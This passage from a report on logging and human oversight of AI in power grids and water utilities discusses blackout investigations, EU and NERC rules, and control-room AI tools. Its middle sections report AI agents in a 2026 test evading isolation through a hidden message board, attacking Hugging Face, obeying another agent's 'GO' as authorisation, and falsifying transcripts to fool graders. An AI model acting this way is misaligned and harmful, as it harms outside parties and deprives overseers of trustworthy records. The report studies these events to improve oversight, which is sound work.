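Meanwhile the parties published accounts based on the data they had. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), submitted its report after seven weeks, using its own "black box" and whatever data others had supplied by then. It said its daily calculations had assumed that every generator would meet its obligations. EPRI, under contract to the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa and relying partly on Iberdrola's measurements, pointed instead to the record low number of large voltage-controlling generators online, and wrote that it was unclear whether the required minimum had been met. The ENTSO-E panel found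 a combination of causes, including some generators that didn't follow the rules on voltage support and reactors that relied on manual switching, so both earlier accounts were partly right.

### A message board that people had seen

The records in these two cases were mostly measurements, but in July 2026 investigators had a very different kind of evidence. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models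 and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Agents had been leaving each other messages in English since 12 May. The first read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Readers can trace who noticed what through OpenAI's technical report and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

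| Date (2026) | What people found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 and 6 July | Responders to an outage found that someone had taken over the package store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which cleared the board, and tests resumed on 7 July |
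| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert about unusual identity-related requests led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI disabled the 311 repositories that agents used for messages, and stopped the test |

The agents built a new board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. People at OpenAI had seen readable messages between agents more than six weeks before the break-in, and responders had correctly identified the earlier board two weeks before the break-in.

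On 27 June and 19 July, responders investigated because of alerts from ordinary security monitoring of network and account activity, not because anyone had read the messages. This isn't quite a fair test of readable records, since OpenAI had not assigned anyone to read the board and did not run its reasoning-trace monitors on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but OpenAI revised the system after the incident, and it is easier to design monitoring that catches a known attack. A page would also have helped only if the person on call had stopped the run, and the person on call on 27 June did not stop it.

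### What the reasoning added

Hugging Face published its own analysis in July, about a month before the other reports. It ran to 23 printed pages and included contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). It covered about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The natural reading of those actions was that the attackers wanted the answers to the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a news article published before the August findings, gives that motive.

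Wijk and colleagues, who had the reasoning traces, came to a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which meant many of them already had the answer. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated grader to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag in a way that wasn't allowed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and got full marks without the attack.

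A complete enough list of actions might have cast doubt on stealing answers as the motive, because it would have shown agents calculating flags days before they touched Hugging Face. It could hardly have shown that they were worried about a check that didn't exist. Some evidence of that worry was in their messages as well as their private reasoning, including a post warning that capturing the flag was "NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". Investigators would probably have found the same motive from a log of the messages alone, but more slowly.

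The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted answers, the obvious precaution is to guard the answers better. If they were stuck on tasks they couldn't legitimately finish, they need a way to stop and say so, which OpenAI now plans to reward. One statistic supports the second explanation without relying on anyone's reasoning. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this unsolved group.

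The traces also recorded decisions not to act. One agent read the board and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't". In a list of commands, it would look the same as an agent that never found the board. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then received a message from a fellow agent reading "GO", with a six-minute deadline. It wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. The command log would show a pause followed by an attack, but the reasoning shows that the agent treated another agent's message as permission. A utility with several agents would badly want to know about that fault.

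All this assumes that the traces reflected what drove the agents reasonably well. Investigators can also disagree about the same traces. OpenAI's technical report mostly describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions online, though its companion article acknowledges that many agents continued after they had the flag.

### Six days and $400,000

The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke to nine researchers there. They also used roughly $400,000 in free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the material for them. That is about $300 per transcript if all the credits had gone on transcripts.

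Wijk and colleagues could not have done the investigation by hand in the time they had, but they call the AI agents they used "often unreliable". The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to follow and often buried the main findings. Some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so the investigators worry that their own account is too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for the analysis, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it provided about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to protect the others, but say they might not have been able to tell.

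People sometimes misunderstood readable text. The first message on the July board, `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, is clearly a call for help. But Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage in some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

The selection of records mattered too. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. This sample would tend to miss agents that read the board and did something else. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the main board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. To check whether any agents were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had sent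 them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

Even these transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly recover them in the time available, so the investigators built a method to estimate when each action happened. In all three cases, people had a huge amount of data but struggled to put it in order.

### Falsified transcripts

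Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, and every instance was a small and obvious test. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. When they gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated grader, never to deceive people.

The 7% is a minimum, since careful falsifications would have been harder to spot. If the search found only half of the affected transcripts, the true share would be nearly 15%. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but don't rule them out.

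OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that agents had altered the transcripts OpenAI gave to investigators. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a different copy from the one investigators received, but otherwise OpenAI's statement is wrong.

The agents tampered with their records because they expected to be judged on them. A utility creates the same incentive if its supplier trains the pump agent on scores that come from the agent's own log. Scoring the agent on measured pump speed and reservoir level would be safer. Signing the log would not help with entries that were false when written, so the utility also needs a second record that the agent can't reach. The investigators had a partial one in the message board, whose contents they could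 compare with the transcripts. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages there, but the investigators never saw one succeed.

Agents discussed the tampering in their reasoning, which they fortunately showed no interest in altering. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If they did not alter their reasoning because they thought nobody would read it, later models may be less candid once they learn that people read it.

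### What the records did for each task of oversight

| Task | Ohio, 2003 | Spain, 2025 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping bad actions | An hour between the first and last key line failures, with no working alarms | Two hours of warning, then 24 seconds | Two weeks between responders identifying the board and the break-in |
| Detecting faults | Phone calls raised doubts before the computers did | Operators saw the voltage swings and reacted | Security alerts worked better than readable messages |
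| Reconstructing events | Almost eight months | Almost 11 months, and some causes never found | Six days on site for preliminary answers |
| Assigning responsibility | Task force named the organisations at fault | Left to national authorities | Models identified, but OpenAI's own response was outside the investigation |

The Ohio failure was probably the most preventable of the three. The task force estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last key line tripped at 16:05 could have averted the wider blackout. The operators had the authority and the time to do this but didn't know they needed to, so a working alarm would have helped them more than any explanation.

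In Spain, no human-readable record could have helped in the last 24 seconds, though automatic switching of the reactors might have. A better record would mainly have helped the panel, which needed fault recordings with accurate timestamps.

OpenAI's staff had the information and the time, but no clear rule about who should stop a test. OpenAI has since introduced one. For the most severe alerts, it expects the people on call to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A water utility could adopt the same rule for its pump agent with little disruption, because each pump would hold its last speed while someone checked.

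Prose was most useful for working out what someone knew or wanted, such as an operator on the telephone in Ohio or an agent stuck on an impossible task. Investigators relied on measurements and clocks to establish the physical sequence of events. This pattern comes from three cases, none of which compared a readable channel with a machine-only channel in the same system.

### Who gets to investigate

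METR had proposed a procedure for AI incidents shortly before its staff went to OpenAI. As The Decoder describes it, AI companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A full investigation would establish what the agents did and why, whether they tried to deceive anyone, and how training produced the behaviour. It could take weeks or months, and the researchers would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, access to training data and the ability to run the models themselves.

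The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model that had provided about 95% of the agents. OpenAI set the date range, and the agreed scope excluded training, safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from reasoning traces to thirty. The investigators say the report notes any other removals that were important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but disclose that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

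Power grids have a more formal arrangement for investigating failures. European law required a panel to investigate the Iberian blackout, and experts from two unaffected grid operators led it, although Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart also had members on it. EPRI lists independence, unrestricted access to evidence and clear rules for sensitive information as prerequisites for an effective investigation. The panel was more independent than the METR and Redwood team because it didn't need an invitation. Its access to evidence was worse in one respect, since some Spanish generating companies had no fault recordings to supply, whereas OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks.

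For the 40 pumps, the utility would own the drive logs and flow readings, but the supplier might hold the agent's reasoning traces and would probably control the model. After an incident, the utility might want to rerun the same version of the model on the stuck sensor's readings to see whether it made the same decision. It could do so only if its contract gave it that right and the supplier had kept the old model.

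## What laws, standards and official guidance require

A contract can give a utility access to its supplier's reasoning traces and old models. Without such a contract, the utility depends on what laws, standards and official guidance require. The main texts call for logs and human control, but none requires AI systems to communicate in a form that people can read. The closest provision is a recommendation that operators keep readable logs of the tools an AI agent uses.

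CISA and eight other cybersecurity agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance on AI agents in general that it wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies.

The EU AI Act makes logging a legal duty, and two draft standards would fill in the details. One is ISO/IEC 24970, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC put to a vote (ISO/IEC, 2025). The other is *prEN 18229-1*, from the European standards body CEN (2026). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its standards CIP-007, on computer security, and PRC-002, on recording disturbances, both require logs, though neither is about AI.

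| Text | What to log | Must people be able to read it? | Who reviews it? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, AI in operational technology | Inputs, outputs, times, AI decisions | Not stated | Operators and engineers | No |
| CISA and partners, AI agents | Prompts, tool calls, memory use, reasoning, decisions, actions | Recommended for logs of tool use | Operators | No |
| EU AI Act | Events relevant to risk, performance after sale and monitoring in use | No, but suppliers must explain how to interpret logs where relevant | The organisation using the system monitors it, and authorities can ask for logs | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
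| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Events chosen according to risk | Optional | No particular reader | No |
| CEN, prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Events over the system's whole life | Enough to reconstruct how the system was working | A regulator or the supplier must be able to | No, but it may become a route to compliance |
| NERC CIP-007 | Logins, failed logins, malicious code | No | The grid company, at least every 15 days for the most critical systems | Yes |
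| NERC PRC-002 | Breaker positions, fault waveforms | Breaker records must be text files | Whoever requests the data | Yes |

These texts show what governments and standards bodies expect, but they are poor evidence of what works. Guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies lists better safety, reliability and trust as benefits of keeping a person in the loop, without citing a study for any of them. The agencies' agreement doesn't show that operators will notice more faults. To measure the effect of a rule, researchers would have to compare plants before and after it took effect, or compare plants it covers with plants it doesn't. Nobody can do that yet for the AI Act's duties on critical infrastructure, because those duties don't apply yet.

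### Guidance for plant operators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, which include agencies from seven countries in all, creates no obligations. It asks operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to log the inputs and outputs. In the agencies' example, a model reads plant data and recommends maintenance, and its audit trail would hold all operating data, including timestamps. The agencies also want the log to identify the AI differently from ordinary users and machines, which would distinguish an AI agent from an engineer on the same server.

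The agencies don't specify a form for the entries. The six-byte Modbus command would probably be enough, as long as the utility also logged the agent's identity, its inputs and the time.

The agencies are more specific about human control. If an AI system only makes recommendations, the operator can put them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies urge caution with systems that influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in. For the pumps, the triggers could be a speed outside 25 to 50 Hz, an outflow that doesn't fit the reported reservoir level, and a command to stop a pump altogether.

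The guidance also states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Safety here means physical safety. Under this advice, a language model could still choose pump speeds if a separate system prevented dangerous pressures, but the model shouldn't decide whether a pressure is dangerous.

The agencies encourage operators to ask for AI outputs that document how the system reached its decision, and to look for models that people can understand. But they say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. This level of confidence seems right, because a better layout for an agent's trace made readers more confident but did not clearly help them catch errors.

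The agencies also ask operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real problems it finds. This matters because even a fairly accurate monitor on the pumps would raise mostly false alarms.

The guidance of May 2026 goes further on what to record. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the guidance tells operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its memory, tool calls and internal reasoning, and to log changes in its identity and privileges. OpenAI's monitors were not reading the traces of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, as an AI company following this advice would have been.

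In TechInformed's account, the recommendation of "human-readable logs of tool use" appears beside lists of approved tools and inventories of software components, so it is probably meant to show which outside tools an agent relied on. It concerns the record of an action and doesn't restrict how agents communicate. A log reading "pump-agent used set_speed on pump 12" would satisfy it, even if the agent had agreed on the speed with another agent by exchanging internal states.

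### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. The critical infrastructure entry in its list of high-risk uses covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry doesn't include railways and aviation because the Act mostly leaves them to their own EU safety laws.

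It is debatable whether the pump agent counts as a safety component. If it does not, the duties on logging and oversight would not apply to it. The preamble to the 2024 text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for it to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure. An agent that chooses pump speeds seems more like part of the ordinary machinery. But the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers health or safety, and an empty reservoir could leave a hospital or a fire crew without water.

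Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Four articles matter most for logs and oversight.

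| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | Supplier |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Supplier |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Supplier |
| 26 | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Organisation using the system |

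A utility that built its own agent would have all four duties. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrotechnical association, lists the purposes of the Article 12 logs: detecting risks and significant modifications, tracking the system's performance after sale, and helping the user organisation monitor it.

Six months of pump decisions produce about 2.1 million entries. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 17,500 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The Act doesn't require anyone to do this. Under Article 26, the utility must monitor the agent on the basis of the supplier's instructions for use, so those instructions will largely determine how many entries anyone reads. A competent authority can obtain the supplier's logs by reasoned request, but has no duty to inspect them routinely.

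Six months is also short for damage that develops slowly. If the agent's frequent speed changes gradually weakened a water main that burst after a year, the utility could lawfully have deleted the log entries from the first six months. The Iberian blackout, by contrast, was obvious at once, so investigators knew which data to preserve.

The Act comes closest to requiring readability in Article 13, on transparency. The supplier's instructions must, where relevant, describe how the utility can collect, store and interpret the logs. For the pump agent, that could be a table showing that register 1 holds the speed in tenths of a hertz, while the log remains in bytes.

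Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision in several high-risk areas, such as hiring, can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that lost its water supply because of an AI agent controlling the pumps would have no such right under the Act.

### Logging and oversight as separate duties

A system could meet the AI Act's logging duty and fail its oversight duty. For example, the pump agent might store every input and command in a well-documented binary format, which would let investigators reconstruct the whole afternoon, but give the control room no way to override it. A system could also fail the logging duty while supporting oversight. Its control screen might show each speed in hertz, the forecast it was based on and a working stop button, but if the system saved nothing, nobody could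 later establish what the operator had seen.

Article 14 is mostly about the second kind of equipment. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. This output is the advice or command in front of them, which may have little in common with the stored log.

Article 14 also requires systems to be designed so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even physicians trained in AI literacy reasoned less accurately after receiving wrong AI advice.

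The European standards, like the Act, treat logging and human oversight separately. Part 1 of a planned series covers logging, and a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards body DIN lists that draft in a catalogue entry dated September 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

A similar separation appears in the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. A companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, with auditability under design and development, and legibility and human oversight under operation and monitoring. The Consensus has no legal force and describes itself as "not a policy document". It does point out that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and check the oversight itself, a difficulty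 that the laws hardly address. A utility that uses an AI monitor to oversee its pump agent would need readable records from both.

### Two unfinished logging standards

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 treats human-readable logs as optional. It says that logs "can be" machine-readable and "can be" human-interpretable, and in an ISO standard "can" marks a possibility, while "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The draft defines human-interpretable logs as those that people such as auditors can understand without complex tools or conversion. It also allows software to convert log data into binary. Logs can also include communication between an AI system and its components, but this is optional too.

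The mandatory parts concern the design of the logging system. Designers must choose which events to log based on risk, and must make related entries linkable where managing the risk requires it and it is technically feasible. The documentation must justify the choice of events and the accuracy of the timestamps. It must also specify, where applicable, how the system handles failures, such as what the AI does if the log's memory overflows. Shaw's experiment tested one possible policy, in which a service refused to answer when it couldn't store a record. ISO/IEC would require suppliers to document a policy but would let them choose which one.

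According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and what is important may change. A list of fields fixed in advance for the pump log would therefore need revising after the first few unexpected events.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is more demanding because it is tied to the AI Act. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account has to let a regulator or the supplier verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't include the shift supervisor among these readers, although the logs are also meant to help the utility monitor the system.

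CEN's draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen, so a record of events could cover the agent's failure to speed up a pump while the reservoir drained. A log of commands alone would contain nothing for that period. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the supplier must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it, which would cover the case of the slowly weakening water main. However, the draft counts disruption of infrastructure as harm only when it can injure people, damage their health or interfere with their fundamental rights, so a shutdown that only cost money wouldn't qualify.

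Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026, when Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, reported their progress in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national members comment. According to the European catalogue, prEN 18229-1 reached enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a later stage, referring to a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970, but still lists the European version as a final draft. The catalogue's planned publication dates for the European texts are 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the duties on critical infrastructure begin.

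CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, an AI standard can now skip its formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. Suppliers could get a usable text sooner, but it might contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

Following either standard will be voluntary. But if the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets it is presumed to conform with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Most suppliers will probably follow the standards rather than interpret Article 12 themselves, so whatever the drafts leave optional may well stay optional in practice.

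### Rules for the North American grid

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for companies on its register and are technology-neutral by design. FERC, the US energy regulator that approves them, describes them as results-based and leaves each company to decide how to comply.

CIP-007 is unusual in requiring someone to look at a log. Companies must record successful and failed logins and malicious code on covered systems, and keep many of these logs for at least 90 days. For the systems with the greatest potential impact on the grid, they must also review a summary or sample at least every 15 days to find unnoticed intrusions. A pump agent would make 172,800 decisions in that time, and the rule sensibly doesn't require anyone to read every entry. But the rule is aimed at intruders, and an authorised AI agent that logged in correctly and sent a bad setpoint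 would leave a normal security log.

AI is a low priority in the plans for changing these standards. *CIP Roadmap*, a July 2026 presentation by a NERC manager (Buchanan, 2026), lists changes on matters such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and cloud services, but none about AI. It also reports a survey in which attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 security risks, far behind supply chains and ransomware. The order near the bottom may not mean much, because there were only 88 responses and 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks. The survey item also concerned attackers who target AI, not AI that makes mistakes.

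The work on cloud standards may still affect AI, because utilities that use large language models will often run them on another company's computers. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a proposed "100-series" of CIP standards that would offer a parallel, more flexible set of rules for cloud and third-party systems. Soo Jin Kim, a vice president at NERC, told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment "is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development".

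Some people in the industry want to change CIP-004 so that AI agents could have access to critical systems. The standard requires background checks and training for people with such access. An opinion article on Energy Central, an industry website, opposes the change, arguing that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid because nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. This test seems too strict, because nobody can definitively audit a person either. But a background check draws on years of conduct, and a person can lose a licence or a job. Neither safeguard has an obvious equivalent for a model that its supplier replaces every few months.

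### NIST, reactors and aircraft

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary, and CISA and its partners refer plant operators to it. It uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system made a decision, and "interpretability" for why it made the decision and what that means to the user. A labelled record of pump 12's new speed shows only what happened. The sentence about the nearly full reservoir, if true, also shows why the speed changed.

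The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes four levels of autonomy, from AI that gives people insight to AI that makes decisions with no human intervention. At the third level, the AI makes decisions under human supervision, which is roughly how the pump agent operates. The plan aims to prepare the agency to evaluate AI and sets no logging requirements for power stations.

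Older reactor rules are much stricter than any of the AI guidance. Under the commission's regulations, only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls. Using other equipment that can affect the reactor's power requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Because these rules rely on an operator's approval, they would bind an AI system's owner regardless of the quality of the system's log. An executive order of May 2025 told the commission to overhaul its regulations, so the wording may change.

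In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to give pilots and other users explanations that suit the situation, and to record enough data for specialists to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. The paper is guidance, not law. Separating these two audiences would be just as useful for operators and investigators at a water utility.

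### Binding rules that specify a readable form

Some binding rules outside AI specify the form of a message or record. NERC's COM-002 requires grid operators to use English for spoken and written operating instructions, unless they agree on another language. The receiver of a spoken instruction normally has to repeat it back. But the rule covers commands from operating personnel, so the English requirement would apparently not apply if an AI agent sent a power plant the same instruction over a machine interface.

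PRC-002 regulates the records of grid disturbances but lets relays communicate in whatever form is fastest. When a grid company receives a request for data after a disturbance, it must supply the sequence of breaker operations as a plain text table with the date, time, substation, device and state. It must supply the waveforms in a standard engineering format that needs software to display. Clocks must agree with universal time to within two milliseconds, a requirement that would have saved the investigators of the 2003 blackout a lot of work.

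Flight data recorders store raw data that nobody can read directly, and EU rules require airlines to keep the documentation for converting it into engineering units.

A rule for pump agents could borrow from both industries by requiring the utility to keep the Modbus traffic as it is, store the drive's manual and register list with it, and produce a labelled table when an investigator asks. This would cost little and require no change to the machine interface, but it would not reveal the agent's reasons.

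An approach that relies on a manual would not work for agents that exchange internal states, because no manual exists for those states. The European logging draft might restrict such exchanges indirectly. If the states were the only evidence of why two agents had emptied a reservoir, the supplier would have trouble showing that its logs gave a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The supplier could reply that a record of the inputs and commands was sufficient, and the draft's definition of traceability doesn't settle whether that is enough.

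## AI in control rooms today

Grid operators have put AI into their control rooms well ahead of the AI Act's duties and the new logging standards. The published accounts of three such systems are fairly clear about what the AI may do and who approves it, but much less clear about logs.

| | GridOptions | AI Genie | Optimizer Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | TenneT, Netherlands | California ISO | Swissgrid, Switzerland |
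| What the AI does | Suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines | Analyses requests to take equipment out of service, answers questions, sends alerts | Orders changes in generation to balance the grid |
| What staff see | Tables and substation diagrams | Chatbot, nightly reports, map | Dashboards |
| Who approves | The operator, for every action | The outage reviewer | Nobody, for individual orders |
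| What the log holds and who reads it | Not stated in the user study | Not stated, though the vendor calls the system auditable | Not stated in Swissgrid's main descriptions |

### Choosing among options at TenneT

A power line can overload while neighbouring lines have spare capacity. Operators can shift the flow by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which is cheap because no power plant has to change its output. The number of possible combinations makes this difficult. If each of eight substations can divide six lines between two busbars (the metal bars that lines connect to), there are 32 arrangements at each substation and about 1.1 trillion in all. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, attributes operators' limited use of the method to this rapid growth in combinations.

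GridOptions searches possible strategies for the next 24 hours and proposes several. It shows evidence for and against each one, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect to reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust. The operator compares the predicted load on each line, picks a strategy and opens a substation diagram to see which switches to change. People then carry out the switching, sometimes by giving directions over the telephone.

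GridOptions therefore affects the grid only through information that people can read and act on. TenneT can work this way because it has hours to decide. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool covers only eight substations and takes so long to run that it can only be used for planning a day ahead. Even so, it showed that simple strategies could reduce congestion on lines by 10 to 20%.

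*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool's entire user group, eight senior operators. All eight completed a walkthrough of 11 small tasks, four of them without difficulty. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators rated the tool's usability at 92 and their workload at zero, but the researchers had picked two of these three because they did so well in the walkthrough. The zero workload rating probably means that the test was easy.

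The test included no poor suggestions, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether operators would notice one. Operators sometimes skipped the substation diagram because they already knew which switches a strategy involved. This saves time, but an operator with that habit might miss an unexpected step in a familiar plan. The study also came partly from TenneT, whose staff had helped to develop the tool.

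### Five hundred requests in eight minutes

The California ISO runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generating equipment out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, estimates that reviewing these requests takes about 40 hours of analysts' time a day, or roughly 3.4 minutes per request.

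AI Genie, which the software company OATI built with the ISO, divides the work among several AI agents. One writes a nightly report on the next day's outages and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and a third watches critical outages and sends alerts as conditions change. The nightly analysis covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

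Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, and his article promotes the product. The figures come from a talk that the ISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan gave at a 2026 engineering conference, so they have some support from the customer. But they measure speed, and the article gives no error rate, no count of recommendations that reviewers rejected, and no updated figure for the 40 hours.

At the same conference, someone asked how to test for critical events that the AI misses. The panel recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. That defence may be weaker than it sounds, since breast-screening readers in one small study caught far fewer of the cancers that an AI had failed to flag. The ISO could test its reviewers by adding a few known problems to the nightly batch and withholding the AI's flags for them.

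A policy that gives reviewers "final authority" over an AI does not show how they use that authority in practice. An outsider would need to know how often they overrule the AI, and even that number can mislead. If they overruled it twice in 500 cases, the AI might be very accurate, or the reviewers might be approving everything that looks reasonable. Planting errors in the AI's output and checking whether reviewers catch them would help to distinguish the two.

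Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented a design for AI agents at the conference, but Khuhro reports no operating results for it. The agents would read grid data in a standard vocabulary called the Common Information Model, run conventional power-flow software, and repeat the usual safety analysis on their own recommendations. The laboratory wants structured data because language models invent categories and sometimes write queries in the wrong language. Clear labels would help the AI as well as the people who check it.

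EPRI's aLLarMa tool lets operators ask plain-English questions about alarms and network data. EPRI (2026) lists faster decisions and quicker sorting of alarms among its benefits, and EPRI offers the tool free for testing. It could be very useful during a flood of alarms. But in the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators took a lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, and a chatbot that relied on the same failed alarm system would probably have missed the problem too. To avoid this, a chatbot would need to check the alarms against live readings from the grid.

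### Swissgrid's Autopilot

The Optimizer Autopilot is the closest of the three systems to the pump agent, because it sends commands without a person approving each one. When generation and consumption in Switzerland diverge, Swissgrid pays producers to raise or lower their output. The Autopilot uses machine learning to forecast the imbalance, then calculates the cheapest combination of reserves to correct it. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the system first uses the reserve that operators previously activated by hand and saves the automatic reserve, which costs more on average, for critical situations.

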